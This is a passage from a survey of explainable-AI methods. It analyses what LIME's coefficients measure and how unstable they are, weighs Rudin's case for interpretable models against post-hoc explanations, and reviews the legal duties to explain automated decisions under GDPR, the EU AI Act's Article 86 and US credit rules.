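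Another option is to combine the explanations from different methods. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) merges them by rank, and to include anchors it converts each rule to a list of importances. A feature scores highly if few cases in the data satisfy the rule's condition on it. In the "not bad" example, where half the texts contain each word, "not" and "bad" would both score 0.5, and the scores would not show that the words only have their effect together. Combining methods also mixes different quantities. An average of a gradient and a Shapley value, for example, does not describe f in any neighbourhood that a user could name.

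The most recent advice is to state the assumptions behind an attribution. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed 105 works, nearly all published before 2025, and concluded that every attribution method makes assumptions. They trace the differences between methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to use, which path to follow between that reference and the input being explained, which perturbations count as local, and which quantity to pass back through a network's layers. In their view, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions.

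This is close to Lipton's demand that every claim of interpretability specify a definition. It would let a reader see, for example, that two Shapley values differ because one analyst used marginal averages and the other used conditional averages. A bank explaining a refusal would still have to choose which reference to use, based on what the applicant needs to know. Comparing the same person with the average applicant and with one who barely qualified can give different reasons for the refusal.

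## What LIME's coefficients measure and how stable they are, 2018 to 2026

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's weights in experiments but did not work out what the weights should be for a given model. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) did this for tabular data in *Explaining the Explainer*. They started with linear models, where the correct explanation is obvious, and found that LIME can give zero weight to a feature the model depends on heavily.

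### Bins and the gradient

For tabular data, the surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature of a synthetic copy falls in the same quartile bin as in the original. If the age bin for a 70-year-old pneumonia patient runs from 62 to 75, the age input is 1 for any synthetic patient in that range and 0 for any other.

Because LIME bins age, its coefficient for age has no simple link to the gradient. If LIME fitted a straight line to f's outputs at ages around 70, the slope would approach the gradient as the kernel narrowed. With bins, a very narrow kernel gives weight only to synthetic patients between 62 and 75. These patients all have a 1 for age, so the regression can't estimate a coefficient for age without patients from other bins, who may be decades younger.

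The coefficient is therefore a comparison between two groups. LIME draws each feature separately, and a copy's weight is a product with one factor per feature, so the ones and zeros for different features are statistically independent. In that case, Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas simplify to a difference between two weighted averages:

$$\beta_j = E_\pi\big[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ in the input's bin}\big] - E_\pi\big[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ in another bin}\big]$$

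The coefficient for age is the average predicted risk of synthetic patients aged 62 to 75 minus the average for synthetic patients of all other ages. Both averages give more weight to synthetic patients who resemble the real patient. This holds when there are many synthetic patients and no penalty on the surrogate's coefficients.

In a linear model f(z) = a₁z₁ + … + a_d z_d + b, the other features average out:

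$$\beta_j = a_j\,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})$$

Here m_in is the weighted average of feature j over the copies inside the input's bin, and m_out is its average over the rest. The slope a_j is the partial derivative of f with respect to feature j, so each coefficient approaches a value proportional to that derivative. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with high probability, the random error with n copies is at most of order 1/√n. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many copies.

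This result is partly reassuring, because a feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero and gets a coefficient close to zero. But the factor m_in − m_out differs between features and can be negative. If risk rises with age, a patient in the youngest bin gets a negative coefficient for age. The negative sign makes sense for this patient, whose youth lowers the predicted risk, but someone who read the coefficient as a slope would wrongly conclude that risk falls with age.

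### A feature that disappears

Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which depends equally strongly on x₁ and x₂ and ignores eight other features. With 10,000 copies and a kernel width of 1, the coefficients for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the other eight were close to zero. At a kernel width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ dropped to zero, but the one for x₁ did not. Anyone who saw only that explanation would think the model ignored x₂.

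To derive the coefficients, Garreau and von Luxburg assumed that each feature follows a bell curve with mean μ_j and standard deviation σ, and that a copy's weight depends on its actual distance from the input x. The weighted copies then also follow a bell curve, with its centre at

$$c_j = \frac{\nu^2 \mu_j + \sigma^2 x_j}{\nu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where ν is the kernel width. A narrow kernel puts the centre near the input's own value and a wide one puts it near the average. In the theorem, the coefficient is

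$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}$$

where α_j is the weighted share of copies inside the bin, and θ_j is proportional to the height of the curve at the bin's upper edge minus its height at the lower edge. If the curve is equally high at both edges, θ_j is zero and the coefficient vanishes, however steep the slope.

In an invented example of the effect, a feature has a slope of 10, a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and a value of 0.5 in the input. That value falls in the bin between the median (0) and the upper quartile (0.674).

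| Kernel width | Average inside the bin | Average outside the bin | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.65 | −2.7 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| Very large | 0.32 | −0.11 | 4.3 |

The value 0.5 is closer to the top of its bin than to the bottom. With a narrow kernel, most of the outside copies that carry weight lie just above the bin, so the outside average is higher than the inside average and the coefficient is negative even though the slope is positive. With a wide kernel, most of the outside copies lie below the bin. At some kernel width in between, the two averages are equal.

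This happens when the weighted copies centre on the midpoint m of the bin, which requires

$$\nu^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{x_j - m}{m - \mu_j}$$

The right-hand side is positive only if the midpoint lies between the feature's mean and the input's value, so not every feature can disappear. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients. In the invented example, the sign isn't reliable either.

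They also calculated the gap between the surrogate's output and f at the input. The surrogate gives the same output for every case in the same set of bins. For a linear model, that output equals f evaluated at the weighted average of the copies in those bins. In the invented example with a kernel width of 1, the surrogate's output is 10 × 0.33 = 3.3, while the model's is 5. More copies reduce the random error but not this gap. The gap is zero only if the input equals the weighted average or if the gaps for several features cancel.

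### The default settings for tables

In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the software as users run it, except that they left out the small ridge penalty and feature selection. The software weights each sample by how many of its features fall in a different bin from the input's, regardless of how far away those bins are. For a linear model, the kernel width then cancels out, and each feature's coefficient is its slope times the difference between its average in the input's bin and the mean of its averages in the other bins.

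No kernel width can therefore make a feature of a linear model disappear, but the number of bins can. Suppose the training values spread evenly from −10 to 10, the input's value is 1 and the slope is 10:

- With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which has an average of 2.5. The other three bins have a mean of −0.83, so the coefficient is about 33.
- With five bins, the input falls in the bin from −2 to 2, which has an average of 0. The other four bins also have a mean of 0, so the coefficient is 0.

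In an experiment with ten features and training data of this kind, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg consider the disappearance a fault because it depends on a technical choice unrelated to the model. Someone who wants to know what sets this case apart could still accept a small coefficient, because a value of 1 is close to the average here. But the feature's Shapley value in this example would be 10 with any number of bins, and neither 33 nor 0 is close to that.

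The kernel width matters again for nonlinear models. In a model of wine quality, one coefficient changed sign as the width increased. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory. They also proved two properties of the default version. A feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, however complicated the model is. If f is a sum of simpler functions, its explanation is the sum of their explanations.

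The second property let them analyse decision trees, which divide the inputs into rectangular regions and give one output for each. LIME can produce artefacts on these models. One example is a model f with two features, each split into four bins, forming a grid of 16 cells. The model returns 1 in one cell and 0 in the other 15. For an input in the cell where f is 1, LIME with default settings gives the first feature a coefficient of 0.34. For an input three rows away in the same column, the coefficient is still 0.22, although f is 0 there and in every neighbouring cell.

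The explanation correctly compares averages, since the column containing the 1 has a higher average than the other columns. But it is misleading about f near the input, where changing the first feature does not change f's value. The default distance contributes to the problem because it treats a cell three rows away the same as an adjacent one. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest basing the weights on actual distance, and note that inputs line up with a distant region less often when there are many features. The same analysis applies to random forests.

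### Text and images

Mardaoui and Garreau extended the theory to text classifiers that represent each word by its TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in the document but rare in the collection. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the model's coefficient times the word's score in the document. For simple decision trees that test whether certain words are present, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the outcome. These results are good for LIME, but people can already read linear models and simple decision trees without it.

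For images, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's coefficient for a superpixel in a linear model is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u)$$

Here J_j is the set of pixels in the superpixel, λ_u is the model's coefficient for pixel u, and x̄_u is the colour that replaces the pixel when the superpixel is switched off. The kernel width does not appear in the formula. By default, x̄_u is the superpixel's average colour, so the differences x_u − x̄_u within a superpixel add up to zero. If the model responds equally to every pixel in a superpixel, for example to its overall brightness, the superpixel's LIME coefficient is therefore zero. Filling switched-off superpixels with black would avoid this, except where the superpixel is already black.

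Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a model that outputs 1 if all the pixels of a certain shape are lit and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 when the replacement colour is black. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide, because the model detects the shape only if the other p − 1 are also present, and each of those is present with probability 1/2. Even a sliver of the shape in a second superpixel therefore halves the coefficient of the first. A shape cut into five pieces gives coefficients of only about 0.06, although switching off any piece would change the output from 1 to 0.

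The linear formula also connects LIME to integrated gradients. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced a network with a linear model built from the network's average gradient between the replacement image and the real one, then applied their formula to it. For each superpixel, this gives the sum of the integrated gradients. To test how closely these sums match LIME, they compared the five superpixels each method ranked highest on two sets of 1,000 images. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either.

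| Network | Images | Jaccard index of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ILSVRC (photographs) | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3 | ILSVRC | 0.35 |

Random choice would score about 0.05 on the photographs. An index of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five, so the resemblance for the larger networks is above chance but weak. The results partly support Lipton's suspicion that LIME adds little when gradients are available, because for smooth, simple networks 20 gradient calculations gave nearly the same ranking as LIME's 1,000 queries. The gradient approximation fails completely for a random forest, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

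### Differences between runs

These formulas describe the explanation that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. A real run uses a few thousand random copies, so a different random seed can give a different explanation.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) measured how much LIME's explanations of an image classifier change with the random seed. The test used 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and ten seeds per photograph. The superpixels were kept fixed, so only the choice of perturbed copies varied. With a kernel width of 0.25, the lists of the top 20 superpixels had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. If an image has 60 superpixels, two random lists of 20 would score about 0.2.

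The weights caused this instability. Tan and colleagues used straight-line distance. At this kernel width, one missing superpixel then reduces a copy's weight to about one ten-millionth, and 10 missing out of 20 reduce it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME switches off about half the superpixels in a typical copy, so almost every copy has negligible weight. The ridge penalty then dominates the regression and pushes all the coefficients towards zero, and small random differences determine their order. Without the kernel, the explanations were more stable.

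Tan and colleagues call 0.25 the default width, but according to Garreau and Mardaoui, the software's default distance for images is cosine distance. With that distance and width, a copy missing half its superpixels gets half the maximum weight. The experiment shows that LIME can be very unstable with a narrow kernel, but it probably overstates the problem for people who use the default settings.

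Tan and colleagues also proved how many copies are enough. With d superpixels, kernel width σ and a probability of at least 1 − δ, LIME's coefficients are within ε of their limit if the number of copies is at least a constant times

$$\varepsilon^{-2}\, d^{9}\, 2^{8d}\, e^{8/\sigma^2} \log(4d/\delta)$$

For 20 superpixels, the factor 2^(8d) alone is about 10⁴⁸. The bound gives a number of copies that is sufficient, but a better proof might show that far fewer are enough. For tabular data with ten features, four bins, outputs between −1 and 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* exceeds 10¹⁸ copies. Yet when Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME with 5,000 copies on linear models with ten and twenty features, the average coefficients over 100 runs matched the theory closely.

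For the same reason, the bound does not prove Tan and colleagues' claim that LIME needs exponentially more copies than their method. It only compares how many copies are sufficient for each. Garreau and Mardaoui proved a bound that grows only as d⁷ for LIME with cosine distance and no ridge penalty. Cosine distance never exceeds 1, so even the emptiest copy keeps some weight, however many superpixels there are. The experiment, in which Tan and colleagues' method needed only 200 to 400 copies for stable explanations, is better evidence for their claim.

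### Nearby inputs and different settings

Sampling more perturbed copies does not help when an explanation changes because the input has changed slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported this instability in 2018, and Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that binning may be one cause. LIME's default version for tabular data uses only the bins that the input's values fall into, so two patients who share all their bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise, while two nearly identical patients on opposite sides of a bin boundary can get very different ones.

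In the earlier example with four bins between −10 and 10, two inputs that are close together can get opposite coefficients. For f(x) = 10x, an input of 0.1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5 and gets a coefficient of about +33, while an input of −0.1 falls in the bin from −5 to 0 and gets about −33. The model's output changes only from 1 to −1. The jump in the coefficient would be the same size even with infinitely many perturbed copies.

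LIME's coefficients also vary with its settings. Changing the kernel width, the number of bins or the replacement for a missing part can remove a feature or reverse its sign. Tan and colleagues compared six replacements for missing superpixels: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the average colour. The lists of top superpixels had a Jaccard index below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 perturbed copies of an image.

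A user can detect sampling noise by running LIME again with another seed, and can check whether the input lies near a cut point by changing the input slightly or looking at the bins. Users can see the effect of LIME's settings only by varying them, and they then need a reason to prefer one result. A report that LIME is "stable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what was varied.

### Repairs

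Tan and colleagues describe several variants of LIME that aim to make it more stable, and propose some of their own under the name GLIME. The variants change different parts of the procedure:

| Variant | What it changes | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLIME | Sampling | Fits the surrogate to a cluster of real training cases, with no random copies | The cases may be too far from the input |
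| ALIME | Kernel | Measures distance between compressed versions of the inputs, produced by a second network | Weights can still be very small |
| S-LIME | Number of copies | Uses a statistical test to decide when there are enough | Takes much more computation |
| GLIME-Binomial | Sampling, in place of the kernel | Draws close copies more often and weights all copies equally | Approaches the same explanation as LIME, including its faults |
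| GLIME-Gauss | The neighbourhood itself | Adds random noise to the image without removing parts | Answers a different question from LIME |

GLIME-Binomial is the simplest improvement. LIME draws many distant copies and then gives them almost no weight. GLIME-Binomial instead keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is 73% for a width σ of 1. This gives close copies the same total influence as LIME's kernel does, without wasting queries.

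Changing the surrogate can solve a problem that better sampling cannot. In the "not bad" example, every kernel width gave different weights because no linear model fits the four texts. A surrogate with an extra term for the pair fits them exactly:

$$g = 0.5 - 0.1\,(\text{not}) - 0.4\,(\text{bad}) + 0.8\,(\text{not})(\text{bad})$$

The kernel width then no longer matters, because no error is left to distribute. But the explanation can become long, since a text with 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs. Anchors also change the form of the explanation. The GLIME framework allows surrogates such as decision trees, although Tan and colleagues used linear ones in their experiments.

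Another option is to leave LIME as it is and report the uncertainty. Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran LIME 100 times on each example and plotted the spread of every coefficient. This takes 100 times as many queries, but it shows which differences between coefficients are larger than the sampling noise. It does not reveal errors that are the same in every run.

Tan and colleagues compared three of the variants on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the top 20 superpixels from different runs, each with 1,024 copies. For GLIME-Gauss, σ is the spread of the added noise.

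| σ | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss | ALIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 |

They also asked ten people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For incorrect predictions, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the mistake, and GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. The groups were small, and neither rating measures an explanation's faithfulness to the model.

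A stable explanation can still be wrong. DLIME doesn't use random sampling, so it gives the same result every time, even if the training cases it uses provide little information about f near the input. When LIME explains a linear model using five bins, it can consistently give a coefficient of zero to a feature with a slope of 10.

The near-perfect 0.998 for GLIME-Binomial may be another example. Under the method's formula, a width of 0.25 gives each superpixel about a one in nine million chance of being removed from a copy. If an image has 60 superpixels, there is less than a 1% chance that any of 1,024 copies differs from the original. If none differs, the regression has no information about which superpixels matter, and the top 20 could be the same in every run only because the program breaks ties the same way.

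## Rudin's objection and the legal duty to explain, 2019 to 2026

The repairs to LIME all keep the black box and try to explain it better. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; final journal version 2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for decisions such as bail, parole or medical treatment, people should replace black boxes with models they can read. Her argument depends mainly on the claims that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and that black boxes are often little more accurate than readable models on tabular data.

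### Explanations that must be wrong

Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the black box it explains must differ from it on some inputs. If a surrogate that people could understand matched the black box on every input, they would not need the black box, which would itself have been interpretable. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she argues that users who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

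Rudin's argument is sound for a surrogate meant to cover all inputs, such as a TREPAN tree, but a local explanation needs to be correct only for some inputs. Even in a decision tree too large for anyone to understand, the answers that lead to one patient's endpoint form a much simpler rule, and the tree gives the same output to every patient who satisfies it. Rudin herself notes that a logical model can be large while each of its explanations is small. Her argument therefore rules out only simple explanations that are correct for all inputs. LIME is still vulnerable to it because a list of weights does not specify which inputs it covers.

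Users can also catch some of the errors with a single query, which shows whether the surrogate and the model give the same output for the case at hand. It does not show whether they produce it in the same way, which Rudin considers the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with both of those features, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores follow a curve as age rises, a linear model cannot fit the effect of age exactly, and giving weight to race can reduce some of the resulting error. The surrogate could then match the COMPAS scores well by using a feature that COMPAS does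 not use.

This criticism applies to surrogates fitted to real records and to Shapley values that use conditional averages. It doesn't apply to LIME's default method for tabular data, which assigns a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the model doesn't use.

An accurate explanation can also leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They show which pixels the network relied on but not how it used them, and a paper that printed only the map for the correct label would make the network seem more sensible than it is. She proposes calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Either term would fairly describe LIME's coefficients for tabular data, which are differences between average outputs.

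### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. With a program called CORELS, she and her colleagues produced a complete model of re-arrest from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if at least one of these holds:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
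- The person has more than three prior offences.

Everyone else gets the prediction "no arrest". CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses theorems to discard most of them without checking them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

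The three rules have similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. But that advantage comes from the small number of inputs, since a fully published formula with 130 entries would have just as many typing errors.

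Courts would apparently lose no accuracy by switching from COMPAS to the three rules, but that does not show that readable models match the best black boxes, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. To support the claim about black boxes, she cites other studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

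Results from other fields vary. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model did as well as a random forest, but on Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data an ordinary decision tree did much worse than a neural network. Rudin objects to such comparisons because older tree algorithms add one question at a time and can miss better trees. Lipton's linear models for hospital records came close to neural networks only when they used features that were hard to understand.

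Comparisons on a fixed data set can also miss a benefit of readable models. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included accounting records for cables from the 1890s. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the records and processing the data again. Its most accurate models used few features.

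Rudin claims only that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable. She accepts that some field may need a black box, though she had not come across such a field. Her own projects are limited evidence, because she specialises in building readable models. She acknowledges that these models can require a lot of computation and knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them. A hospital without such analysts could lose accuracy by using a readable model on data where she would lose none.

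When a readable model is available, its explanations are exact. Rudin gives the example of a scoring system that adds or subtracts one point for each of five facts about a prisoner's age and past arrests:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of arrest within three years | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone who scores 2, including a point for being aged 18 to 24, has a predicted risk of 73.1%. Without that point, the risk would be 50.0%. Anyone can work this out from the table, and the answer doesn't depend on a kernel width or random seed. A judge can also see what the score leaves out. With COMPAS, by contrast, many judges may not know that the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and so may not realise they need to consider it separately.

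Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems the better place to start because it would produce the evidence needed to enforce the stronger one. But both rules require someone to decide which models count as interpretable. Rudin says there can be no all-purpose definition, and a company that wants to keep its black box could exploit that.

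### Idealisation, images and debugging

Philosophers such as Will Fleisher have replied that an explanation can be wrong in places and still give people real understanding. Scientists routinely use idealisations, which deliberately simplify or distort. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still explains why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. On this view, a linear surrogate can misdescribe how a black box calculates its output and still show what that output depends on.

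The reply shows that some inaccuracy need not disqualify an explanation, but it is less successful as a defence of LIME as people use it. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, such as when a gas is close to condensing, and they can measure the error. A LIME user who receives ten weighted words usually doesn't know where the explanation holds or how large its error is on freshly perturbed copies of the input. The comparison with science therefore supports using a surrogate when its users have checked where it is accurate.

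Another reply is that some data allow no readable alternative. A single pixel, unlike a column in a patient's record, has no meaning, so a short formula over pixels would be hopeless. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate on images and that interpretability is harder to define there. She still thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Her case is strongest for the tables of personal data that courts and lenders use.

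An explanation used for debugging also doesn't need to be as accurate as one used to justify a decision. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to respond to the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. A developer can test such an explanation by covering up the word or retraining the network without it, and loses only some time if the explanation is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly tested their repairs to the newsgroup classifier on new web pages. A rejected loan applicant usually can't query or retrain the model, so they have to rely on the explanation.

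### When the provider and the recipient want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, generalized this difference into a distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, the people who provide and receive an explanation want the same thing. The paper's examples are debugging, scientific research and, to a degree, medical diagnosis. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. A bank that has refused a loan has a reason to provide an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the applicant may use it to argue that the decision was discriminatory.

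Lipton noted in 2017 that little work on interpretability considered how people might contest a decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that most technical papers assume the people giving and receiving an explanation cooperate, while most laws that mention explanations are meant for situations where they are in conflict. People who want to contest a decision, or do better next time, need the explanation to be true.

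They see two obstacles. The first is that the real reason may be missing from the data, because the model has no information beyond its features. If smoking caused a patient's disease but the records contain only age and blood pressure, an explanation might name age. This can happen even when everyone is cooperating. The second is that a complicated function has no unique "true reason" for an output, even in terms of its own features. To illustrate this, they applied four explanation methods to one person's prediction from an income model with 12 features. One version of SHAP gave a large value to the first feature, while DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse the decision, gave the largest value to the ninth.

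Disagreement between explanations is a nuisance for a developer, but in a dispute it lets a bank choose which explanation a loan applicant receives. Providers can also manipulate explanations to hide what a model relies on. When people explain their own decisions, repeated contact can discourage them from giving false explanations, because others will stop trusting them if they are found out. Bordt and colleagues point out that this depends on being able to test the explanations over a long period. A loan applicant typically gets one explanation and has no way to test it.

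They conclude that an examiner would usually do better to test the model's decisions directly, and that a society unwilling to give the owner of a black box any discretion should forbid the black box. This is harsher than the argument requires. A regulator could prescribe a method and its settings in advance, so that banks couldn't choose an explanation case by case. But the regulator would need a reason to prefer those settings, and the bank would still design the model.

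Rudin describes a similar conflict between the sellers of a model and the people it affects. A company can profit from a secret risk score and face no consequences when a typing error keeps someone in prison. Sellers often answer that secrecy stops people from gaming the score. Rudin replies that people can game a score mainly when its designers have measured the wrong thing, and that raising one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That is a good aim, but scores in use do not always achieve it. Lipton gives the example of borrowers who improve their scores by requesting higher credit limits.

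### EU data protection law

Rudin complained that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seemed to require an explanation without making clear whether it had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations that make automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. The phrase "an explanation" appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which does not have the same legal force as the articles. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues concluded that only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) could settle what these provisions required.

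It did so, in part, on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. According to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this ruling did not know what information the agency should provide, so it asked the CJEU.

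According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. The release adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

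The press release mentions no explanation method, so whether LIME would satisfy the ruling is open to interpretation. A list of weighted features may help show which data counted. But the surrogate's weighted sum is not the procedure the agency applied, because the black box never calculated it. A company that sent only LIME's weights would need evidence that they faithfully summarise the real procedure for that customer. A published scoring system like the one with five facts would meet the requirement much more easily.

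Shapley values are also poorly suited to the Court's suggestion about different data. A feature can have a Shapley value of zero even though changing it would reverse the decision, as with "bad" in the "not bad" example. A company that relied on Shapley values could therefore tell a customer that an entry contributed nothing when changing that entry would have reversed the refusal. The company can find out what a change would do by changing the entry and querying the model again.

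The result is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt". Rudin doubts that such explanations are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that matters can differ from person to person, and partly because they are hard to combine with facts outside the database. Often several changes would each reverse a decision, and the company can choose which one to mention. Still, someone with access to the model can check a counterfactual with a single query.

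The ruling also gives someone other than the provider a chance to check the explanation. Companies that believe an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. According to the CJEU, national law may not impose a blanket rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This outside review reduces the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues describe, but only for people who pursue the matter that far.

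### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation, in Article 86. Bordt and colleagues examined the draft in 2022 and found transparency duties but no general duty to explain. The right was later added with little discussion, according to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc.

The law firm page *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* (Mishcon de Reya) reproduces the article's wording. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision affecting a person on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the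 decision.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision does not require that a machine made the decision alone. It should therefore cover a manager who reads an AI system's score and then rejects a job applicant. But it is narrower in that it applies only to the listed high-risk systems. AlgoSoc's contributor expects it to have limited effect for this reason, and because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right.

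A LIME or Shapley output could not satisfy Article 86 by itself. It describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, but not the model's role in the procedure, such as whether the manager could overrule the score or what else the manager considered. It could help identify the main elements of the decision if the score largely determined it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, adds that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. By that standard, a list of weights would also need to be correct enough to serve as evidence.

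The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date from which the Act applies in general. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. This did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. For the systems in Annex III, these rules apply only from 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Until then, Article 86 probably has little practical effect, although a court could read the provisions differently.

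The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems from the Act if they were already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that introduces a model in 2027 and makes no significant design changes might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

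### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before LIME existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to a statement of the specific principal reasons for a refusal, known as an adverse action notice. Telling applicants that they did not reach the qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be factors that the scoring system actually used, and lenders may not leave out a principal reason. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

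The commentary accepts several ways of selecting the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar. An invented lender with a pass mark of 90 shows how the two comparisons work:

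| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 38 | 33 | 8 | 3 |
| Debt | 15 | 30 | 29 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 65 | 113 | 92 | 48 | 27 |

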